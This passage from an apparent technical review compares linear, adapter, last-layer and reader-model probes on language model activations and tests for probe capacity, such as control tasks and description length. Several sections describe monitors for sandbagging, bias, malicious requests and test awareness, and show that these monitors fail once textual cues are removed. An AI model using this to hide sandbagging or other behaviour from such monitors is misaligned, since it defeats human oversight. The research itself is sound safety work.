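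The table gives the AUROCs. In the long-form tests and TriviaQA, an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. MATH has no entities to label, so each solution's score is the highest score of any token in it.

| Test set | Llama 8B: linear / adapter | Llama 70B: linear / adapter |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.854 / 0.894 | 0.867 / 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.856 / 0.896 | 0.873 / 0.906 |
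| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 / 0.965 | 0.948 / 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.845 / 0.885 | 0.864 / 0.875 |

On LongFact, the 8B adapter probe puts about 27% fewer pairs in the wrong order than the linear probe. At a cut-off that flags 10% of the supported entities, it finds 68% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 59% for the linear probe. The gain doesn't seem to need the full training set. With only 2,000 training answers per model, adapter probes for three other models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, still gained 0.04 to 0.06 on LongFact. But each answer contains many labelled entities, so 2,000 answers provide far more supervision than 2,000 labelled sentences.

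The exception is MATH with the 70B model, where the AUROC rises by only 0.011 and the share of wrong solutions found at a 10% false positive rate falls from 69% to 65%. The fall may be chance, because the test has 500 problems and only those the model got wrong count towards that share. But neither probe was trained on mathematics, and it is plausible that part of what the adapters learn is specific to invented entities.

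### How fair the comparison is

The two probes share their readout layer, training data and probe loss, so the gain can be attributed to the adapters more clearly than most gains from MLP and attention probes can be attributed to a single cause. The shared layer may still favour the adapters, because they can move information to whichever layer the probe reads, while a linear probe can only use information that is already there. Obeso and colleagues report no search for the linear probe's best layer, whereas Lee and colleagues chose the best one for each model and dataset when they studied hallucinations. A better layer might have closed some of the gap, but it might also have made little difference, since Anthropic researchers found on another task that linear probes did well up to a model's final layer.

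Labelling errors complicate the size of the gain. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of them, and it wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Suppose such mistakes are random, so that a share *α* of the entities labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share *β* of those labelled supported are really false. Then

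measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *α* − *β*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If both shares were 10%, a perfect detector would score only 0.90, about what the adapter probes scored on LongFact. The true gain would then be larger than the measured one.

Real labelling mistakes aren't random, however, and the adapters may have learned to reproduce the labeller's systematic mistakes better than a linear probe could, which would inflate the measured gain. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the AUROC for the 8B model rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923. Probes that mostly reproduced the first labeller's mistakes should have scored lower. This suggests that such mistakes aren't the main explanation for the gain, although the two Claude models may share some of them.

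Adapter probes also work on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained one on each of their five models, fed it answers from the other four, and usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. The probes therefore can't depend much on traces that a model leaves when it makes something up. They seem to detect information that the reading model can extract from the text, as one would expect if adapter probes measure usable information. Larger models made better detectors, although they also had larger adapters.

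Adding adapters to a model does not guarantee a good detector. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence in their own earlier answer contained a hallucination. On long answers, the models had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68 before this training, and it improved only marginally afterward. The adapters did far better when trained with a score on each token, possibly because token scores show where the error is more precisely than a single "Yes" for the whole sentence.

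### Keeping the model's answers the same

To limit the side effects of the adapters, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty:

total loss = (1 − *λ*) × probe loss + *λ* × penalty

They tried two penalties. The text penalty is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalty measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is 0 when the two are identical. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often a judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the changed model's answers to the original's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

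| Method | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen model | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, text penalty, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The headline scores come from the third row, where the adapters clearly made the model's answers worse. The last row is better evidence for practical use, because the adapters kept 90% of their gain while the answers stayed as good as before.

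The KL penalty constrains only the model's output, so the adapters can still compute something new and write it to directions in the activations that barely affect the next token. Unchanged answers therefore don't show that the probe read information the model already had.

With a weak penalty, the computation added by the adapters can change the model's output. In an informal test with the readout at the last layer, a 70B model with adapters named the wrong referee for a match, as the original model had, but added that it could not confirm the answer. Obeso and colleagues saw such changes only when the readout was at the last layer, where the probe reads the same activation that produces the next token.

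Even the best of these probes makes many mistakes. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B declined to answer short factual questions when an adapter probe's score passed 0.5. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted 19% of the questions instead of 76%, so it gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before.

### Retraining only the last layers

Researchers can test how much of a model's computation needs to change by training a few layers at its end. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They kept most of a large Claude model frozen and retrained a copy of its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. The copy branches off the original model, so the original's answers don't change and the only extra computation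 is running the copied layers. After each prompt, they added a question about whether the prompt was harmful and trained the copy to complete the answer.

The training set had about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included disguises that were not in training and about 2,500 prompts from people who had successfully attacked other models. False alarms are a serious problem in a system with many harmless users, so Cunningham and colleagues used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

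With one layer retrained, the detector performed nearly as well as the same model with every layer retrained, and about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% of the main model's computation. The performance of the best linear probes was between that of separate classifiers that use 2% and 9%. Performance showed no clear trend when 2 to 16 layers were retrained, and any improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs.

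Cunningham and colleagues retrained every weight in the copied layers, so these are not low-rank changes. They don't give the size of their model, but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million weights, 32 times as many as the rank-16 adapters above. A retrained last layer still receives frozen activations, and in that respect it is more like the probes of the previous section than like adapters spread through the model. It is in effect a large nonlinear probe that reads all the tokens at one layer and starts from the model's own weights instead of random ones.

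The lack of a trend therefore suggests that, for this target, the frozen activations near the end of the model already contained nearly everything retraining could use. The added question probably helped, because the frozen layers had processed it along with the prompt. But it can't explain the whole advantage over linear probes, since one of the linear probes read the activation after a similar question.

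Retrained layers also generalised better than their validation results suggested. They did as well on the test as fully retrained smaller models, despite a much higher loss on held-out data similar to the training set. Comparing the methods only on that held-out data would have favoured the smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues caution that nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly, so their ranking might change against an attacker who knew about them.

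### When adapters do worse

Fabien Roger, a co-author of that study, reported the opposite result from an informal experiment of his own, in which a classifier with LoRA adapters did worse than a linear probe. He attributed this to overfitting to the training distribution. Even a weakly regularised linear probe could already classify the training set, so the adapters had no training errors left to correct, but they gave training more ways to fit features that would not carry over to new data.

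Roger tried the adapters only quickly, and thought a better search for training settings might have changed the result. He also hadn't tried penalising changes to the activations, which he thought might act as regularisation. Obeso and colleagues used a similar penalty, based on KL divergence, and it slightly lowered the AUROC on LongFact. But LongFact resembles their training data, so that result doesn't show whether a penalty helps on unfamiliar data, which was Roger's concern.

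Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) published a comparison that shows both outcomes, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They wanted to predict a model's benchmark performance without waiting for it to write its answers. They had OLMo3-7B, an open model whose developers released saved copies from throughout its training, answer each question eight times. The probes had to predict from the question alone whether at least half the answers would be correct.

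| Benchmark | Training questions | Linear | Adapter | Submodel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 10,000 | 0.602 | 0.552 | 0.674 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,500 | 0.504 | 0.674 | 0.783 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 6,000 | 0.471 | 0.698 | 0.778 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 5,200 | 0.731 | 0.773 | 0.801 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100 | 0.597 | 0.657 | 0.916 |
| MBPP (programming) | 710 | 0.582 | 0.703 | 0.782 |
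| Average AUROC | | 0.581 | 0.676 | 0.789 |

The submodel is a small transformer that reads the frozen activations of every token, with each of its layers receiving the activations of one layer of the main model. It beat the adapters on all six benchmarks even though it couldn't change the model. Adapter probes are a very powerful family, but training evidently didn't find the best ones. Here, reading a wide span of activations from a frozen model helped more than the adapters' ability to change the model.

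Liu and colleagues' linear baseline looks too weak to support their further conclusion that the relation between activations and success is highly nonlinear. They trained a linear probe on each layer and averaged the predictions, including those from early layers that may contain little useful information. The result on MATH, 0.471, is slightly worse than guessing. Lugoloobi and colleagues had used linear probes on another model's activations to predict success in mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.78. So the adapters' average gain of 0.095 is partly due to the weak baseline.

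Adapters also lost accuracy as the main model continued to train. An adapter probe trained on the copy from step 200,000 scored 0.674 on that copy and 0.568 on the final one, while the submodel's score fell only from 0.764 to 0.751. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the adapter's form. Training fits *BA* to a particular *W*, so when *W* changes, *W* + *BA* no longer computes what it did. Adapters are therefore inconvenient for following a model over time, because they need retraining whenever it changes.

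### Reader models

Adapters can also go into a second model that reads the first model's activations. The activations stay frozen, as with an ordinary probe, but an entire language model replaces the probe.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed training a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, because ordinary probes return only a number or a single token. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a much wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with its own LoRA adapters. Researchers run the original model on a text and save its activations. They give the oracle a question containing placeholder tokens and insert one saved activation at each placeholder, and the oracle writes an answer.

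The oracles' training data had about a million examples, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. About 60,000 were questions with answers, and 600,000 asked the oracle to identify words before or after a given position in an ordinary document. The word-identification examples need no human labels because the document contains the answers. Without further training, the oracles could uncover facts and goals that researchers had trained into a model but that did not appear in the text it was reading. They matched or beat specialised tools on most of the tasks that Karvonen and colleagues tried.

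A linear probe needs a new labelled dataset for each target, whereas an oracle needs only a new question. But the oracle also has more capacity. Hewitt and Liang's warning about expressive probes fully applies to a reader that can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer from the text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which describes a reader for several different models, first trains a map from the activations into a frozen reader so that the reader reproduces the original text. It then adds LoRA adapters to the reader and trains it on questions.

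An adapted model may also be able to answer without using the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether an oracle could use a Qwen model's activations to recover facts that the model censors. But the oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen model, so its own weights already contained those facts, and it was more likely to state them when it received no activations. Fine-tuning seems to have made the oracle less likely to refuse, which could easily be mistaken for an ability to read activations.

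Researchers have tried to reduce these problems by changing the training data and the design of the reader. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trained the oracle on text that the model itself had written and on questions that could not be answered by reconstructing the text. Hallucinated and vague answers became somewhat less common. Letting the oracle read several layers lowered its training loss but did not substantially improve its results on other tests.

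In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce (2025) limit how much information the reader gets from the activations. An encoder turns the activations into a short list of active concepts, and the reader sees only this list. This gives the reader less material from which to reconstruct a text than thousands of numbers per token would. The system could still detect hidden hints and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

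Data seems to matter a great deal for all these designs, as one would expect of high-capacity probes. *Predictive Concept Decoders* reports that both the concepts and the answers improve with more data. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles improve with the amount and variety of their training data, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports the same for its questions.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) use a different training signal. A reader describes an activation in words, and another model is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. Automated investigators using these descriptions did better than the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Rebuilding the activation tests whether the description carries information about it, but a description that only restated the input text would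 also help rebuild it.

### What oracles miss

A reader model can also fail to extract information that a linear probe finds easily. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and learned to give clues without saying it. Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on the activations of the original model and of the fine-tuned copies, using the same questions, and asked each oracle for the secret word.

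One might expect an oracle to read a model best after training on that model's activations. It did worst. For copies trained only on the game and willing to give clues, the results were:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| a copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

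The failure is specific to the secret word of the model an oracle was trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. This is probably because traces of the secret word were present in all of an oracle's training activations but rarely helped answer the training questions, so training would favour adapters that ignore the word.

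Linear probes on the same models' activations identified the secret word more than 98% of the time, where guessing would give about 17%. This comparison favours the probes for two reasons. First, they learned from labelled examples and chose among six options (five words and "none"), while the oracle had to produce the word from its whole vocabulary. Second, the training and test data included examples from the same fine-tuned copies, so a probe could succeed by identifying the copy. The probes were about as accurate when the copies answered questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", which suggests they relied at least partly on features that identify each copy.

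Bersia and Gaintseva also looked for the word inside the oracles. In the "leaf" oracle, a linear probe near the last layer distinguished the five words 93% of the time when the models were giving clues, almost as often as in the oracle trained on the original model. But when they applied the oracle's output matrix to the same layer, "leaf" typically ranked 8,788th among all tokens, compared with 3rd in the oracle trained on the original model. They conclude that the oracle represents the word but doesn't output it. The probe alone doesn't prove this, because it read activations averaged over the oracle's answer, and it could also succeed if the oracle always answered "tree" for "leaf". Removing adapters gave stronger evidence. The correct word's probability recovered most when they removed the adapters from layers 18 to 23, so the oracle could use the information without them.

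An oracle's failure to name something is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack it, even though an oracle has far more capacity than a linear probe. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study by Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that oracles do significantly worse when researchers have to build them from the suspect model itself instead of a safe base model. They tested a worst case, in which the model fully showed its trained-in quirks, and left open whether an oracle built from an early copy of a model can still examine a later one. The secret-word experiment gives some reason to think it can, since the oracle that had seen only the original model read its fine-tuned copies best.

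## Testing whether a probe has too much capacity

Testing on new examples doesn't detect a probe that has learned to add up restaurant bills itself, and it can also miss memorisation if the training and test texts share a vocabulary. A probe that has memorised that "river" is a noun will label "river" correctly in new sentences, whether or not the model represents parts of speech. Researchers also check how well the same probe performs with random labels, an untrained model or very little data.

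### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example is a probe that reads one word's activation and chooses among 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often so that the labels kept roughly their usual frequencies. Every occurrence of a word then got that word's tag, so if "river" drew "past-tense verb", it was labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence.

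They trained the same kind of probe, with the same settings and activations, on these random tags. No rule of grammar predicts the tags, so the probe has to work out from the activation which word it is reading and memorise that word's tag. For words that did not occur in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

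| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising words. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since its 71% accuracy on the random tags is far higher than guessing would achieve.

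Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain MLP probes, did not make them more selective at part-of-speech tagging. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer sentences and applying weight decay each made them more selective, but only over a narrow range of settings.

The large MLP also often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found separate features for names and plural endings and combined them itself.

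Low selectivity doesn't prove that an MLP's extra accuracy comes from memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings that raised selectivity, the MLP fell to 90.5% and the bilinear probe rose to 91.0%. But an MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, so some of the information about grammar may be nonlinear.

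### Untrained models

Another check is to train the probe on the activations of an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network instead of ELMo's own layers. A linear probe then reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. With an MLP probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher, at 97.1% against 97.0%. Judged by accuracy, ELMo's second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context.

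The linear probe's selectivity, however, was higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang conclude that each word is easy to identify from the untrained network's activations, so the probe can rely on memorised words. The word is harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so the probe must get much of its accuracy from something the model has learned.

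The result of this check depends on which weights the researcher resets. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all the weights of GPT-2 Small, and an MLP probe's accuracy at part-of-speech tagging fell from 94% to 48%. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept the trained word vectors, which already hold much of the model's information about individual words. That baseline isolates what the layers above the word vectors have learned.

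### Whether control accuracy measures the probe

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe, though selectivity is meant to correct for the probe's capacity. A probe can only give "river" its random tag if it can tell from the activation that the word is "river", and this is easier with some activations than others. Li and colleagues ran the control task on the trained and random versions of GPT-2, using the same probes and random tags for both. An MLP probe scored 69.6% with the trained model and 45.7% with the random one, and logistic regression scored 48.8% and 35.8%.

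They also tested a very different kind of probe, which puts 200 trained vectors, called a prefix, in front of the text and uses GPT-2 itself to predict the tag. Li and colleagues note that a prefix can be seen as a form of adapter, because it changes the computation inside the model's layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |
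| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |

(The logistic regression reads only the last layer and the MLP a learned mixture of layers, so they differ in input span as well as form.)

The prefix ranks worst of the three probes on selectivity but best on the random model, when its score is compared with the 12.6% that always choosing the most common tag would give. Li and colleagues rely on the random-model result and conclude that the prefix learns little on its own.

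That conclusion is doubtful for probes that work through the model's own layers. A prefix or an adapter works by steering trained layers, so it can do almost nothing with random ones. Suppose a trained model adds up a restaurant bill only when an adapter makes it do so. The adapter would also fail in an untrained model, but that failure wouldn't show that the trained model was adding up the bill without it. A low score on a random model is therefore good evidence that an external probe isn't doing the task by itself, but weak evidence about an adapter.

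Selectivity can also be low because of the task. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models and six languages. For a word's inflection, such as past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 in most languages. For its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", selectivity was near zero. They conclude that models store word identity by memorisation, but a simpler explanation is that finding a word's dictionary form means picking it from thousands of words, which is almost what the control task requires. Selectivity would then be near zero however the model stored its words.

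Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole approach because mutual information doesn't distinguish between a probe that learns the task and one that reads the answer from the activations. They keep the labels and change the input instead. Their "control function" replaces each activation with something less informative, such as replacing a word's BERT activation with its fixed fastText vector, and they measure how much information the probe loses.

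Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between reading an answer and learning the task. They point out that a probe's log loss can be low either because the activations hold a lot of information about the target or because the probe's error is small. They also show that, with perfect randomisation, selectivity measured in log loss and the control-function measure differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

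Their experiments support this less clearly than they suggest. They trained probes with more than 10,000 different settings and ranked them by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by the control-function measure, which uses log loss. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. They call this close agreement because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single method correlated just as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are weak, so a probe that looks highly selective in accuracy may not look selective in log loss. Researchers who report selectivity should say whether they measured it in accuracy or log loss.

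### Ruling out a particular explanation

More recent work adapts the control task to what the probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the second run gave the right answer, they labelled the activation "recovering". A linear probe then predicted the label from the activation alone. For Llama-3.1-8B at layer 29, the probe's AUROC on new questions averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks.

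Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so the probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a token is. Giving words random tags would not test for this. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead shuffled the real labels among all the activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the tenth token were labeled as recovering the answer, 30% still had that label after the shuffle, but they were a random 30%. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can succeed only by learning how often activations at each position recover the answer.

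These control probes had an average AUROC of 0.552, which gives a selectivity of 0.284, compared with 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. Selectivity was positive for every task in both models, although it was only 0.04 for one task in Qwen. Position therefore explains little of the probes' performance.

The shuffle also breaks the link between a label and its question, so it doesn't test whether the probe recognises easy questions. A probe that did would also have high selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested on new questions, so such a probe would have to recognise easy kinds of question, not just particular questions.

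### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how difficult it is for a probe to achieve its score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a data set, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on that block. They now have identical probes, so Alice can use the probe's predictions to compress the second block. Each label costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. They retrain on the first two blocks, Alice sends the third, and so on. The description length is the total number of bits:

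description length = cost of the first block + log loss on each later block, from a probe trained on all the blocks before it

Here is an invented example with 1,600 statements, half of them false. Each cell gives the bits per label and, after the slash, the bits for the block.

| Labels sent | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe) | 1.0 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 / 40 | 1.0 / 100 |
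| 201–400 | 0.3 / 60 | 0.9 / 180 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 / 120 | 0.7 / 280 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.3 / 240 | 0.3 / 240 |
| Total | 560 | 900 |

On the last block both probes have a log loss of 0.3 bits, or about 95% accuracy. That score alone doesn't distinguish them, but probe A was nearly as good after 100 examples, and probe B needed 800. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits from the start would have needed 480 bits to encode all 1,600 labels. Learning the task added 80 bits to that total for A and 420 for B. Probe A might be a linear probe on a late layer, where the model has already computed whether a sum is correct, and probe B a large MLP that learns to add using activations from an early layer.

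Description lengths are only comparable for data sets of the same size. Another 100,000 labels would add 30,000 bits to each total. B's total would still be 340 bits higher, but that would be a difference of only 1% instead of 61%.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, with about 950,000 training words and an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, the MLP got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. This made selectivity negative, which makes sense because the word alone determines the random tag, while the real tag can depend on context. Yet the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302. On ELMo's first layer, they took 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the word vectors with ten sizes of MLP. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases,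 but the real tags had the shorter description in all ten.

A second version of the method also sends the probe's weights. Training removes units that add more to the message's length than they save, so the method finds a suitable probe size without a separate search. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

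Description length also separates trained from untrained models better than accuracy does. In another set of part-of-speech data, probes scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random layers above the word vectors. The description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, compared with 462 for the word vectors alone. So random layers, which only mix in information from neighbouring words, accounted for 168 of the 270 kilobits saved by ELMo's first layer. The two versions of the method usually agreed, but on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, ELMo's second layer did better than a random one under one version and slightly worse under the other.

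### Accuracy against complexity

The version that sends the weights requires a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely and so take fewer bits to send. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe. Sending labels in blocks avoids an explicit prior, but the result still depends on how well the researcher trains the probe.

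They propose to show the whole trade-off instead. They train many probes of different sizes on the same activations and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. They keep only the probes for which no other probe is better on one measure without being worse on the other, and these form a curve called the Pareto frontier. In Hewitt and Liang's table, with accuracy on random tags as a rough measure of complexity, the MLP with 10 hidden units would drop out, because the linear probe is as accurate and memorises less.

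Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity in several ways, including the size of a linear probe's weights and how well an MLP can fit training data with shuffled labels. Their results show that simplicity can't be the only goal, because the simplest probes did best on one-hot vectors, which contain only the identity of the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy on parts of speech than BERT, whatever the size of the probe's weights.

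They blame the task, because a dictionary that looks up each word's tag in the training data is already 86% accurate in English, which leaves little for a good model of context to add. When they had probes predict the whole syntax tree of a sentence, BERT did clearly better in most languages. The area under the English curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, although fastText was slightly better in Marathi. If a large probe does no better on a trained model than on a simple baseline, the task may be too easy.

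### Shortcuts pass these tests

A probe can pass all three tests without detecting truth. Suppose every false statement in a data set happens to contain the word "actually". A linear probe can learn to detect this word from a handful of examples and will classify held-out statements from the same data set perfectly. Random labels destroy the link between the word and the label, so the control probe can't use it and selectivity is high. The description is short because the shortcut is easy to learn, and the probe sits at the simple end of the Pareto frontier.

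Something similar happens with real probes. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests linear probes meant to detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The text often reveals the behaviour, for instance in the instructions or the model's written reasoning. Removing that text lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. In a further test, on models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the ordinary tests with the text left in. This further test changed the model as well as the text, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference.

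Linear probes for malicious requests did even worse in *The Illusion of Intent*, where removing the most predictive words cut their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes still responded to something in the remaining text, but they now usually ranked malicious requests below benign ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test mostly responded to the layout of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

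All these probes were linear, so even simple probes can learn shortcuts, but more capacity can make the problem worse. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model took an answer from its memory or from a passage in the prompt. In the training data, the passage contained the answer only when the model had to take it from there. A probe could therefore succeed by checking whether the answer appeared in the passage.

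Brink and colleagues tested this with decoys, passages that contain the right answer in an unrelated context. On two ordinary sets of questions, a linear probe and an MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B both scored above 95%. On the decoys, the linear probe scored 72.4%, while the MLP scored 54.1%, which is close to guessing. They conclude that the MLP had overfitted to the repeated answer and that the linear probe had found a more robust signal.

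This is plausible, but it rests on one model, and the probes also combined the layers differently, with the MLP's method favouring a small number of them. Brink and colleagues also didn't check that the decoy passages were irrelevant, so some of the labels may be wrong. The linear probe probably wasn't just detecting that a passage was present, because it still attributed 92% of the answers to memory when they paired questions the model could answer from memory with random passages.

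They also trained classifiers on the passages' text, without activations. These scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally, while the probes scored above 0.9. This test takes little compute and shows how well the wording alone predicts the label, but it only detects shortcuts that the text classifier can learn.

### Capacity or data

A researcher can test whether a failure comes from capacity or data by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If a probe's lead over a linear probe disappears with fewer hidden units or stronger weight decay, the lead probably came from capacity. Probes that memorise words or learn to add fail in this way. If both the probe and a linear probe score much worse on text without the suspected cue, the cause is the data. The sandbagging and malicious-request probes failed for this reason, and making them smaller would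 not have helped.

The linear probe lost more than 20 points on the decoys, which suggests a weakness in the training data. The MLP did as well as the linear probe on ordinary questions but lost 18 points more on the decoys, most likely because of its extra capacity.

Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut. Removing it requires different examples, such as false statements without the word "actually" and true statements with it.

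## Testing whether a probe has enough capacity

A probe can pass every check for memorisation and still be too weak. When it scores poorly, the model may lack the information, but the probe may also have too simple a form, read the wrong layer or token, or need more labels or better training. Some of these explanations take minutes to test and others take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quickest. A researcher can show at most that larger probes capable of finding more information did not find it, because no experiment can rule out that an even larger, untried probe would do better.

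### Compare training and test scores

A probe that does badly even on its training examples won't improve much with more of them. Its form is probably too simple, its input span too narrow, or its penalty too strong. A probe that fits its training examples well but fails on new ones more likely has too few examples or has learned a shortcut.

*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) gives an example of each pattern in an image model trained to identify fonts. A linear probe on the frozen model quickly levelled off at 36.6% accuracy, while retraining the whole model eventually reached 95.9%. A nonlinear probe on the same frozen features might do better than the linear one, so the linear probe's ceiling doesn't support the paper's conclusion that those features are insufficient for the task. Full retraining had the opposite problem. With 87.2 million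 trainable weights and about 575 images per font, its loss on new images increasingly exceeded its training loss. Low-rank adapters kept that gap narrow.

The training score isn't very informative when there are few examples. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, so a perfect fit doesn't show that a linear function suits the target. The comparison is useful once the examples clearly outnumber the weights, or when the regularisation penalty that works best on validation data keeps the probe from memorising.

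### Try other layers and tokens first

The choice of layer and token can greatly affect how well a linear probe works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on the last token of a prompt to distinguish tests of a model from real use. In five models, the probes worked best in the middle or late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance everywhere except the first few layers, so the paper also reports scores averaged over all the prompt's tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also found that last-token probes were consistently poor at recognising requests with serious consequences, where the evidence is often spread over the whole conversation.

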